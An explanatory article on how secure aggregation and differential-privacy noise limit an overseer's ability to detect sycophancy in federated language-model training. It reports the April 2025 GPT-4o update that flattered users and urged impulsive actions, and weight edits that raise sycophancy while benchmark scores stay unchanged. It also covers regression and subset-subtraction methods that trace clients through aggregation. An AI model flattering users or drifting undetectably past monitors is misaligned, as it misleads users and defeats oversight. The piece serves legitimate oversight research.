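# What secure aggregation and differential-privacy noise let an overseer learn from federated model updates

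## What does an overseer see when a language model is trained on many private devices?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes in the model's numbers to a central server, which combines them into an improved shared model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Brendan McMahan and colleagues, and lists early uses in Google's phone keyboard and Apple's iOS.

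The arrangement protects clients' data, but it also removes much of what a developer would normally use to check how a model behaves. The overseer is whoever has to answer for that behaviour, and it must judge the model without seeing the clients' prompts, the outputs they receive or the individual updates they send. This loss may be tolerable for a keyboard that predicts the next word, but it matters more for a chatbot that people consult about their health or their marriage.

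### One round of training

Avent and colleagues divide a typical round of training into five steps. The server selects some clients, which for phones usually means devices that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. These clients download the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes its update, the difference between the model's parameters before and after training. The server collects an aggregate of the updates. It then applies the aggregate to the shared model, which is the starting point for the next round.

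Suppose one parameter is 2.00 and three clients finish training with 2.03, 1.98 and 2.02. Their updates are +0.03, −0.02 and +0.02, which add up to 0.03 and average 0.01, so the new shared value is 2.01. A real system does the same for millions of parameters at once.

Two privacy protections apply when the server collects the updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets the server learn the total of 0.03 but not the three numbers that add up to it. Differential privacy limits the magnitude of each client's update and adds random noise to the total.

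Avent and colleagues give orders of magnitude for training on phones: 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days in total. A phone will probably take part only once in a given training task, so nobody can build up a history of what it tends to send. Users also don't normally talk to the model while it is being trained. It is on their devices only for training, and they get the finished version after a separate launch process, so there are no live conversations during training that could reveal a problem.

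### The LoRA adapter

A large language model has billions of parameters, too many for a phone to retrain and upload, so most federated work on such models trains only a small add-on. The usual choice is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced for centralised fine-tuning in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA.

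Take a frozen matrix with four rows and four columns, and let B be a single column and A a single row:

```
B = [ 0.5 ]      A = [ 1  0  2  0 ]
    [ 0   ]
    [-0.1 ]
    [ 0   ]

BA = [ 0.5  0   1.0  0 ]
     [ 0    0   0    0 ]
     [-0.1  0  -0.2  0 ]
     [ 0    0   0    0 ]
```

Training eight numbers has changed a matrix of sixteen, and the reduction grows quickly with the size of the matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank eight, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, contains 65,536 numbers, while the matrix itself contains nearly 17 million. Hu and colleagues trained 4.7 million parameters for a model of 1.5 billion, and could train as few as 0.01% of GPT-3's 175 billion, or about 17.5 million. At the start, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

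In a federated system, the clients send changes to these small matrices. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares schemes that train and send both matrices, schemes that alternate between them, and one that freezes A and sends only B. When both matrices vary, averaging them separately can give a different result from averaging their products. If one client has B = 1 and A = 1 and another has B = 3 and A = 3, their products are 1 and 9, which average 5. Averaging the factors first gives 2 × 2 = 4. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) aims to reduce this discrepancy. The discrepancy disappears when A is frozen and identical on every client, because only B varies.

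The shared model runs on the averaged factors, so anyone who has those factors has the true model. The discrepancy is between that model and what the clients separately learned, which makes it less troubling for the overseer than it looks.

### What reaches the overseer

The overseer may have the base model from before federated training, the noisy sum of the updates for each round, and the series of shared models that the sums produce. The sums and the shared models contain much of the same information. If the server adds the average update each round, subtracting the model after round 40 from the model after round 41 gives the sum for round 41, apart from a scaling factor that the server chose.

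An overseer can sometimes also see a list of who took part in each round. A federation of hospitals can keep such a list because each hospital has a name and the system can address it. In the phone setting that Avent and colleagues describe, the list may not exist because the server has no client identifiers to look up.

The overseer does not see what people typed, what the model answered, or which client sent which update. It can query the shared model, but it has to guess what the clients' users would ask.

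### Sycophancy, and how approval can train it

These gaps are especially awkward in the case of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to go along with a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures it by collecting prompts that convey a false belief and recording how often the model's answers endorse that belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat wider definition, inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment where the context calls for correction or resistance. Both definitions require knowing what the user said and whether it was right. Counting how often a model agrees would not measure sycophancy, because agreeing with a correct statement is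 not a fault.

Training on user approval can produce the behaviour without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers the way those people would, and further training moves the language model towards high scores while keeping it near its starting point. In the idealised case the new probability of an answer is proportional to

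old probability × exp(β × reward),

where β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model endorses a certain false belief in 20% of its answers, and that every endorsing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. With β = 1 the odds of endorsement rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.41, and the rate goes from 20% to about 29%. Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule. Sycophancy rises exactly when, among the original model's answers to such prompts, agreement goes together on average with a higher value of exp(β × reward). The shift also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the original rate of agreement, so a model that almost never endorses the belief to begin with will barely move.

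How often people's preferences lean this way is less clear. In three large sets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues computed how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and much of it came from cases where agreeing was appropriate. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but −2.3 points in a set built to capture diverse values across five countries. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main cause. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at successive stages of training, and found most of the behaviour in place before preference training began.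 Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

The two findings are reasonably consistent. Approval can push a model towards flattery, but the push is often small and depends on who is approving. A small push is the difficult case for an overseer, and it is a realistic one for federated training because researchers have started to move preference training onto clients. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a system in which clients train a selector that picks the better of two answers, while the language model stays frozen. According to *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026), other methods train a single shared language model on many clients' preferences.

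### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of the behaviour getting past checks comes from OpenAI, which has far more access than any federated overseer. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

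OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), saying that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

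Before release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It discovered the problem by watching two days of real use.

OpenAI could observe usage and feedback as they came in. A federated overseer would be at a disadvantage here, because a private system keeps that kind of evidence on the device. But the earlier failure occurred because OpenAI had not made a sycophancy test part of its release process, although it was free to run one. An overseer who holds the shared model could also run such a test before release.

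### "Silent failures"

*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) defines a silent failure as a decline in a model's behaviour that triggers no ordinary performance alarm and that the privacy design of federated learning makes harder to notice. The paper lists six kinds: amplified bias, miscalibrated confidence, growing unfairness between clients, local training that erodes general abilities or safety, poor performance outside a client's own domain, and "alignment erosion", the gradual loss of safety, persona or factual reliability while task accuracy stays high. Creeping sycophancy fits most naturally under alignment erosion. Oh and Bui point out that small losses can accumulate because each round starts from the previous round's model.

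Oh and Bui argue that monitoring normally relies on access to data, model internals and correct answers, but secure aggregation hides the individual updates where trouble would often show first. Averaging, they add, makes failures still harder to detect, since one confined to a few clients may hardly change a global score. To see whether existing tools fill the gap, they rated six benchmarks from federated learning and six that test the trustworthiness of models in central settings against their six failures. None of the federated benchmarks measures alignment erosion directly and one measures it partially, whereas four of the central ones measure it directly.

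They say that the ratings involve interpretive judgement. They also conclude that the central benchmarks need a kind of model access that conflicts with federated privacy. This is persuasive for the personalised versions on each client's device and for behaviour that appears only on clients' own prompts, but much less so for the shared model, which the server holds. Avent and colleagues treat running standard test sets on the shared model in the datacentre as a normal part of the workflow.

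Oh and Bui provide a taxonomy and a survey of the field. They did not measure how large a behavioural change must be before an overseer could see it in the summed updates. Measuring this requires expressing the behaviour as a quantity in the same space as the updates.

### A behaviour as a direction

A model's trained parameters, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Training moves this point. A behavioural direction, written v, is a vector of length 1 in this space. Moving the point along v makes the model show more of a particular behaviour, such as sycophancy.

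Experiments show that such directions exist. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get what they called a task vector. Adding this vector to the original model strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Subtracting a vector made by fine-tuning on toxic comments cut the toxic share of output from GPT-2 Large, an early language model, from 4.8% to 0.8%. A random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction came from the vector's direction.

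Sycophancy has directions of this kind too. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* found them in a model's activations, the intermediate values computed while the model processes text. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) converted activation directions into changes to the weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, one such change raised a sycophancy score from 3.6 to 94.6 out of 100. The model's score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, went from 68.26 to 68.21, so anyone watching only that benchmark would have missed the change. An overseer could use this method because it needs the model and some contrasting prompts but no further training.

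However, these edits were deliberately strong and changed full weight matrices. In an adapter, the effect of a change to B depends on A, so unless A is frozen, an overseer has to recompute v as training continues.

Multiplying an update and v entry by entry and adding up the results gives the update's component along v, which is how far the update goes in that direction. A behaviour has low magnitude when this component is a small part of the update's length. Low magnitude describes only the weights in one round, so the behaviour's eventual effect on users may not be small.

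The following settings make the question concrete:

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 10 million | entries of the LoRA matrices |
| n | 1,000 | clients in each round |
| C (clipping norm) | 1 | greatest length allowed for one client's update |
| z (noise multiplier) | 1 | standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate of the sum, divided by C |
| a (behaviour share) | 0.01 | one client's component along v, as a fraction of C |
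| k (carriers) | varies | clients in the round whose updates push along v |

The first two values lie within the ranges that Hu and colleagues and Avent and colleagues report. The value of a is an assumption. With this value, a full-length update is at 89.4 degrees to v, almost a right angle, and the behaviour accounts for one ten-thousandth of the update's squared length. The update's component along v is still about thirty times larger than chance would produce, since an update pointing in a random direction in 10 million dimensions would typically have a component of about 0.0003.

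If k clients each push by 0.01 along v, the sum moves by k × 0.01, which is 0.1 for ten clients and 10 for all thousand. If all thousand push the same way, the average update moves the model by 0.01 per round. Over 500 rounds, which is at the low end of the usual range, the model would move a distance of 5, five times the maximum length allowed for a single client's update. How much more sycophantic this would make the model depends on the model and can be determined only by testing its behaviour.

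## What does secure aggregation hide, and can a behaviour still be traced to particular clients?

Secure aggregation delivers the sum of the updates to the server intact, including a shift such as k × 0.01 along v. It hides what each client contributed to that sum. An overseer can therefore still check whether the model is drifting towards sycophancy, but will find it much harder to tell whose data is responsible.

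### How the masks cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard protocol, which is designed for phones that lose their connection without warning and cannot contact one another directly. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Each client's message then looks random, but the masks cancel out when the server adds the messages up.

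The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo some number R, so counting returns to zero on reaching R, as the hours on a clock do at twelve. Clients therefore have to turn their updates into whole numbers. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the protocol, does this by clipping, scaling and rounding. The wrap-around helps keep each update secret, because every masked value is equally likely whatever the update was. In ordinary addition, a very high masked value would suggest a high update.

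Take the three clients from the earlier example, whose updates for one parameter were +0.03, −0.02 and +0.02. In hundredths these are 3, −2 and 2, and with R = 100 the −2 becomes 98. Suppose that clients 1 and 2 share the mask 41, clients 1 and 3 share 77, and clients 2 and 3 share 15. The client with the lower number adds and the other subtracts:

```
Client 1:    3 + 41 + 77 = 121   sends 21
Client 2:   98 - 41 + 15 =  72   sends 72
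Client 3:    2 - 77 - 15 = -90   sends 10

Server:     21 + 72 + 10 = 103   obtains 3
```

The server obtains the correct total of 3, or 0.03. It cannot recover the individual updates from the messages. Updates of 10, −20 and 13 with masks of 10, 1 and 2 would have produced the same three messages, and suitable masks exist for every other set of three updates that adds up to 3. Bonawitz and colleagues state this as a lemma, which says that the masked values have the same distribution as random numbers with the right sum.

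R has to be large enough to hold the largest possible total. If 1,000 clients send 16-bit numbers, each parameter needs 26 bits. For 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues put the protocol's total traffic at 1.73 times that of sending the updates unprotected. Most of the increase comes from the extra bits per parameter.

### When a client drops out

Each pair of clients derives one short secret, the seed, from keys they exchange through the server. Both clients expand the seed into the same long list of random-looking numbers, which they use as masks, because exchanging a separate mask for each of several million parameters would be far too slow.

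Suppose client 3 agrees on its masks but loses its connection before sending anything. The server's total is 21 + 72 = 93, although the updates of clients 1 and 2 add up to only 1. The extra 92 is the sum of the masks 77 and 15, which client 3 would have subtracted. To let the server remove these masks, every client splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the other clients, encrypted so that the server can pass the shares on but not read them. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, while t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

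This repair can expose a client's update if the client was only slow. Suppose client 3's message of 10 arrives after the others have given up its key. The server would then know both masks, so it could add 92 to 10 and get 102, which is 2 modulo 100 and is client 3's update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by adding a personal mask, which each client chooses alone and also splits into shares. The server may collect shares of a client's pairwise key if that client dropped out, or shares of its personal mask if it stayed. Honest clients never hand over both for the same client.

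At the end of a run, the server has one sum of the updates from the clients that stayed. If the server follows the protocol, it can pool its knowledge with fewer than t clients and still learn only those clients' updates and the sum of everyone else's. A stricter version protects against a server that misreports which clients dropped out. It needs an extra round of messages, in which the clients sign the list of remaining clients, and a public registry that links each client to a key.

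### The inspections that no longer work

Most defences against bad updates compare updates with one another. *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) reviews the main ones. Krum keeps the updates closest to the majority. The median and the trimmed mean limit the influence of extreme values on each parameter, and FLTrust checks whether an update points the same way as one the server trusts. All of them require readable individual updates and cannot work from the sum alone. For example, the updates 3, −2 and 2 have a median of 2, while 10, −20 and 13 have a median of 10, but both sets add up to 3. For the same reason, the server cannot sort clients into groups with similar updates.

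The server cannot check that an update has a reasonable size. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that encryption lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters. Clipping therefore depends on the clients' own software, unless the protocol makes them prove that they clipped their updates.

For an overseer concerned about sycophancy, the most serious loss is probably k, the number of clients whose updates carry the behaviour. Ten clients that each push by 0.01 along v move the sum by 0.1, and so does a single client that pushes by 0.1. The overseer can't tell these cases apart from the sum, but would want to respond to them differently, because the ten clients may have users who like being agreed with, while the single client may have strange or manipulated data. The sum also hides pushes that cancel out. If 500 clients push by 0.01 towards sycophancy and 500 push by 0.01 away from it, the total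 along v is zero, although the shared model doesn't move along v either.

Nath and Kasyap recover some of the lost comparisons by randomly dividing the clients into clusters of four or five and aggregating each cluster separately. The server can then look for a cluster whose sum differs from the rest. They designed the scheme for quantum hardware, but the comparison would also work on ordinary computers. The scheme gives each client less privacy, because its update is combined with only three or four others instead of hundreds. The comparison is also imprecise, because the server sees an unusual client's update only as part of its cluster's sum.

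### Measurements that survive

Anything the overseer can calculate by multiplying the entries of an update by fixed weights and adding up the results survives aggregation completely. The component along v is a calculation of this kind. If u₁ to uₙ are the clients' updates, then

v · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) = v · u₁ + v · u₂ + … + v · uₙ.

Suppose a model has two parameters and v = (0.6, 0.8). Three clients send the updates (3, −1), (−2, 4) and (2, 2), whose components along v are 1.0, 2.0 and 2.8, or 5.8 in total. The server receives only the sum, (3, 5), whose component along v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. The overseer can therefore measure the clients' combined effect along v without seeing any individual update.

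The same holds for any number of directions, and for any detector whose score is a weighted sum of the update's entries. An overseer can also do this later, using sums recovered from stored copies of the shared model. But the overseer cannot compute quantities that depend on how the clients differ, such as the variance of their components or the largest component, from the sum alone.

Rounding the updates to whole numbers adds little error. If each parameter can range from −1 to 1 and clients use 16-bit numbers, one step is about 0.00003. A client that rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average, adds an error along v of roughly 0.00001. For 1,000 clients the combined error is about 0.0004, compared with the 0.1 that ten carriers produce. Secure aggregation alone therefore barely affects this measurement, and the main obstacle is the noise that differential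 privacy adds.

### How much one sum reveals about one client

The protocol's guarantee is that the server learns nothing beyond the sum, which leaves open how much the sum itself reveals. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, set an upper limit on this. They use mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In one round, the information that the sum carries about any one client's update is at most

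(r/2) × ln(n/(n − 1)) + c × r / ((n − 1) × b),

where n is the number of clients, b is the number of examples each client uses, r is the number of independent directions in which the clients' gradients vary, and c is a constant that depends on how those gradients are distributed.

The first term is the value for exactly Gaussian updates. In any one direction, the other n − 1 clients act as noise with n − 1 times the variance of a single client's update, so the sum has n times that variance. The information the sum carries about that client's update is half the logarithm of the ratio of total variance to noise variance, n/(n − 1). The second term allows for updates that are not exactly Gaussian, and it shrinks as clients average over more examples. Both terms fall roughly in proportion to 1/n.

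With 1,000 clients, the first term is about 0.0005 nats per direction (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so a single sum reveals almost nothing about how far one typical client pushed along v. But the bound adds up over directions. If updates varied independently in all 10 million parameters of the running example, the first term alone would allow about 5,000 nats (7,200 bits) of leakage, which is a weak guarantee. The leakage may be much smaller in practice. When Elkordy and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, they estimated that leakage fell below 5% of the information in a client's batch once 20 clients took part, though it rose with the number of rounds.

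The proof also assumes that every client's data comes from the same distribution, that each client computes a single gradient per round, and that the gradients satisfy technical conditions, such as having independent components after rescaling. An overseer who wants to find the source of a behaviour is looking for clients whose data differs from everyone else's, and the bound does not apply to those clients because they violate the first assumption.

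Mutual information is also an average, so it can conceal a bad case. Three of the same researchers, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), discuss an example in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* with four clients, three of which have zeros in the last quarter of their parameters. In that quarter the sum is the fourth client's update, so secure aggregation does not hide it. The other clients' combined update can provide differential privacy only if it varies in every direction in which a single client's update could. The researchers conclude that this almost never happens in deep networks, so secure aggregation needs added noise to give a formal guarantee.

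### Solving for individuals when participation changes

The server can learn much more about one client by combining several sums than it can from a single sum. Suppose that clients A, B and C each have a constant component along v. In one round A and B take part and the total is 0.03. In the next, B and C produce 0.01, and then A and C produce 0.02. The only solution is that A contributes 0.02, B contributes 0.01 and C contributes nothing.

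Federated systems routinely produce such equations because they select different clients in each round. The server can write the selections as a participation matrix, with a row for each round, a column for each client, and a 1 wherever a client took part. Real components vary from round to round, so the equations hold only approximately, and the server has to use regression to find the values that fit best. Regression can fail completely if the selections are unhelpful. For example, when all clients take part in every round, each round repeats the same equation with new random variation.

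*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) turns this idea into a method called PROLIN. PROLIN uses only information an honest server already has and some auxiliary data that resembles the clients' data, whereas some earlier attacks on secure aggregation require a malicious server that tampers with the model.

In each round, the server starts from the current shared model and uses its auxiliary data to simulate honest and misbehaving updates. It trains a logistic regression to tell them apart. The regression is based on a weighted sum of an update's entries, so its weights play the same role as v. The server applies these weights to the sum of the real updates to get the total score of the clients that took part.

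After enough rounds, the server uses the participation matrix to estimate each client's average score. Kerkouche and colleagues do this with ridge regression, which discourages extreme estimates, and they give less weight to rounds in which the detector separated the simulated updates badly. The server then searches for the most probable labelling of clients as honest or misbehaving, given these averages, the observed totals and the scores of simulated updates of each kind.

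An earlier method reconstructed every entry of every client's average update before applying a detector, so small errors in thousands of entries can add up in the detector's result. PROLIN estimates only one number per client, which is usually more accurate. An overseer who already knows the direction associated with a behaviour would need only that number.

The main experiments had 50 clients, five of which misbehaved. Ten clients took part in each of 300 rounds, so each client contributed about 60 times. Some misbehaving clients computed an honest update and sent its opposite (gradient inversion). Others trained the model to make larger errors instead of smaller ones (gradient ascent). Kerkouche and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that misbehaved with the share of misbehaving clients that were flagged. A perfect score is 1. PROLIN's lowest score in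 any scenario was 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the earlier method. On images of digits and clothing, PROLIN reached about 0.8 within 80 to 100 rounds. The earlier method scored higher in some tests, including one gradient-ascent test where it scored 1.00 and PROLIN scored 0.76. But when the number of clients rose from 50 to 200, the earlier method's score on that attack fell to 0.21, while PROLIN's fell less.

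This early work used very small models, versions of the old image-recognition network LeNet with roughly 20,000 to 60,000 parameters. The misbehaviour was also blatant, since a client that reverses its update changes all of it, whereas a sycophantic client in the running example has a component of only 0.01 along v. Kerkouche and colleagues left subtler attacks to future work and acknowledge that differential privacy can prevent this kind of inference.

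A rough calculation shows what the weaker signal would mean. Let N be the number of clients in the whole federation, T the number of rounds, q the fraction of clients that takes part in each, and τ the typical variation of one client's component along v from round to round. When T is much larger than N, ordinary regression recovers each client's average component with a standard error of about

τ × √(N / (T × (1 − q))).

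With PROLIN's 50 clients, 300 rounds and q = 0.2, the standard error is a little under half of τ. If τ is 0.01, the same size as the behaviour share a, a carrier's estimate is only about two standard errors above zero. That is enough for suspicion, but it would also falsely accuse one or two of the 50 clients. With 200 clients and the same number of rounds, the error is at least as large as the signal.

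The formula also implies that regression cannot distinguish individual phones. A phone usually takes part once, so all the phones in a round have identical columns in the participation matrix, and regression can estimate only their average.

### FedAttr: tracing watermarked text in a language model

*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) presents a more recent method, for a language model of useful size, to find out which members of a federation trained on documents that their licence did not cover. The owner of the documents puts a watermark in them, a hidden pattern that a model picks up when it trains on the text. The paper tests two watermarks. One favours a secret list of words. The other consists of invented facts, such as the names of designers at a clothing company that does not exist, which a model could only learn from the documents.

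Testing the shared model shows whether somebody used the documents. To find out who, the server in FedAttr requests the summed updates of several subsets of clients in the same round. Half of the subsets contain the target client and five others, and half contain five clients but not the target. The server averages the sums in each half and subtracts the second average from the first. The other clients' updates cancel on average, leaving an estimate of the target's update.

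For a smaller example, suppose that clients A, B, C and D have updates of 5, 1, 2 and 3, and that A is the target:

| Subsets with A | Sum | Subsets without A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | B, D | 4 |
| A, C, D | 10 | B, C | 3 |
| Average | 9 | Average | 3.5 |

The estimate is 9 − 3.5 = 5.5, fairly close to the true value of 5. More subsets would bring it closer.

The shared model absorbs the watermark after a few rounds, and every client starts from this model, so even an innocent client's updated model tests positive. FedAttr's next step, differential scoring, corrects for this by testing the shared model with and without the client's estimated update and keeping the difference. A comparison method that was given every client's true update but skipped the subtraction wrongly accused between 57% and 71% of the innocent clients. An overseer looking for sycophancy would face the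 same problem, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the behaviour was present before preference training began.

FedAttr then adds up a client's scores from all T rounds and divides by √T. As T increases, this keeps random variation about the same size but lets a steady signal grow. A client that scores 3.3 in each of five rounds gets a combined score of 3.3 × 5/√5 ≈ 7.4, well above the accusation threshold of 4.

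Zhang, Guo and Huang fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, by training LoRA adapters with 24.1 million parameters. Ten clients took part in all five rounds, and three of them had training data that was 20% watermarked documents. FedAttr identified all three and flagged no other client, with both watermarks and with two ways of combining the adapters. It also made no errors with 100 clients and a smaller model. It added 32 minutes to 8.5 hours of training.

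These results came from clients with similar data. When Zhang, Guo and Huang divided the data very unevenly, FedAttr found only 67% of the guilty clients but still flagged no innocent ones. With an even more uneven division, it also flagged 11% of the innocent clients. The cancellation works less well when the other clients' updates differ greatly from one another. Running ten rounds instead of five brought the detection rate back to 100% with the less uneven of these two divisions, so the problem can be overcome if the same clients keep taking part. None of their experiments added differential-privacy noise.

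### Why these results do not carry over easily to sycophancy

FedAttr assumes that the server may choose its subsets freely, which removes most of secure aggregation's protection. In the table above, the server can calculate A's update exactly, instead of estimating it, by subtracting the sum for B and C from the sum for A, B and C (8 − 3 = 5). FedAttr rejects selections in which the other clients would mask the target too weakly, but this selection passes its test. In the main experiment, the server collects 100 sums per round from ten clients, and any ten linearly independent sums are enough to calculate every client's update exactly.

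The paper's privacy bound does not rule this out, because it extends the bound of Elkordy and colleagues to the averaged estimate that the server passes to the owner of the documents and does not cover a server that keeps the separate sums. An overseer with this much freedom might as well inspect the individual updates. A few companies might reasonably agree to that, but calling it attribution with secure aggregation still in force would be misleading.

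A deployment can also prevent it fairly easily. Each run of the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues produces one sum. To get the sum for a different subset, the server needs clients to mask the same update again in a new run, and their software can be set to reject that request. FedAttr uses subsets of at least five clients, but this does not protect against subtraction, because two large subsets can differ by a single client, and subtracting their sums reveals that client's update.

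PROLIN is harder to forbid because it needs no special requests. However, it needs clients that take part many times and a server that can recognise them each time. Hospitals and banks meet both conditions. For phones, the operator can let each device take part only once or keep no lasting identifiers. The stricter version of the secure aggregation protocol makes lasting identifiers harder to avoid, because its registry ties clients to keys, and a phone that reused its key would be recognisable across rounds.

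Even with favourable access, sycophancy is harder to trace than a watermark. The owner of a watermark designs it to be found and knows what an innocent client looks like, because a model that has never seen the invented facts will reproduce them only by luck. Sycophancy has no such clean baseline. Ordinary conversations contain some flattery and some correction, so honest clients' updates will have components along v of various sizes and both signs. Weaker signals are also harder to detect. In FedAttr's tests with invented facts, the average score of guilty clients fell from 14.12 to 4.74, only just above the threshold, when the watermarked share of their data fell from 20% to 5%.

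There may also be no particular clients responsible for the drift. If a general liking for agreeable answers causes it, hundreds of clients each contribute a little, and a list of the largest contributors would be close to arbitrary. Attribution is more useful when a few clients contribute unusually much, for example because one hospital's feedback form rewards reassurance. PROLIN could plausibly find such a client in a federation of a few dozen members that trains for several hundred rounds without added noise.

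Clients would have reason to object, however. Kerkouche and colleagues used the same regression to find out which clients had a particular image in their training data, with F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.86 in two of their settings. FedAttr partly guards against such misuse because the server cannot test for a watermark without the key held by the documents' owner. A test for sycophancy needs no secret key, so a server able to trace sycophancy to a client could do so alone, and could look for other things in the same way.

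## What do clipping and Gaussian noise do to an update?

Secure aggregation gives the server an accurate sum of the updates. Differential privacy changes that sum. Each client clips its update, shortening it if it exceeds a set length, and either the clients or the server adds random noise. Both steps affect what an overseer can measure along v, but the noise interferes less than its overall size suggests, and in some systems the overseer can avoid it.

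### The clipped and noisy sum

A client whose update is u sends

clip(u) = u × min(1, C/‖u‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. With C = 1, a client divides an update of length 4 by four and sends an update of length 0.5 unchanged. The noisy sum is

clip(u₁) + clip(u₂) + … + clip(uₙ) + E,

where each entry of E is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation z × C. The server divides the result by n and adds it to the model. Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DP-LAC*, describe this as the de facto standard method for private federated learning.

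Clipping stops any client from changing the sum by more than C, so noise proportional to C is enough to blur any one client's contribution. A client can also push the sum along v by at most C, and reaches that limit only if its update points entirely along v. In the running example, a push of C equals the combined push of 100 ordinary carriers.

### What ε promises

Let M be the whole training procedure, and let D and D′ be two groups of clients that are identical except that one of them includes an extra client. Training satisfies (ε, δ) client-level differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

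Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one client, with all its data, can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

Suppose an observer thinks it is 50% likely that a certain hospital took part. Ignoring δ, the released model can raise that probability to at most 88% if ε is 2, and at most 99.97% if ε is 8. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve less.

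To get from z to ε, many researchers use zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which tracks the privacy loss with a single number ρ. One participation costs ρ = 1/(2z²), and the costs of several rounds add up. *Energy Efficient Federated Learning with Hyperdimensional Computing over Wireless Communication Networks* (2026) gives the conversion

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

With z = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a phone that takes part once has ρ = 0.5 and ε ≈ 5.3, while a hospital that takes part ten times has ρ = 5 and ε ≈ 20.

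The guarantee compares training with and without one client, so it does not necessarily hide what many clients have in common. If all thousand clients in the running example push towards sycophancy, removing one changes the total push from 10 to 9.99. The guarantee allows the overseer to discover the total push of 10. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that, for the same reason, protecting each user separately may not keep a document secret if many people paste it into a chatbot.

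Two values of ε are comparable only if their guarantees cover the same unit. Many papers report ε for a single training example instead of a whole client. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) notes that example-level protection may be unsuitable when each client is a private user. For instance, a person's liking for flattery shows up across hundreds of conversations, and a guarantee for each conversation protects that pattern much more weakly.

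### Clipping can turn the average

Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction. The average of several updates can still change direction, because clipping shortens some of them more than others. Take two clients and two parameters, with C = 1 and v pointing along the second parameter:

| | Update | Length | Clipped update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |
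| Client 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Average | (3.4, 3.7) | 5.0 | (0.7, 0.1) |

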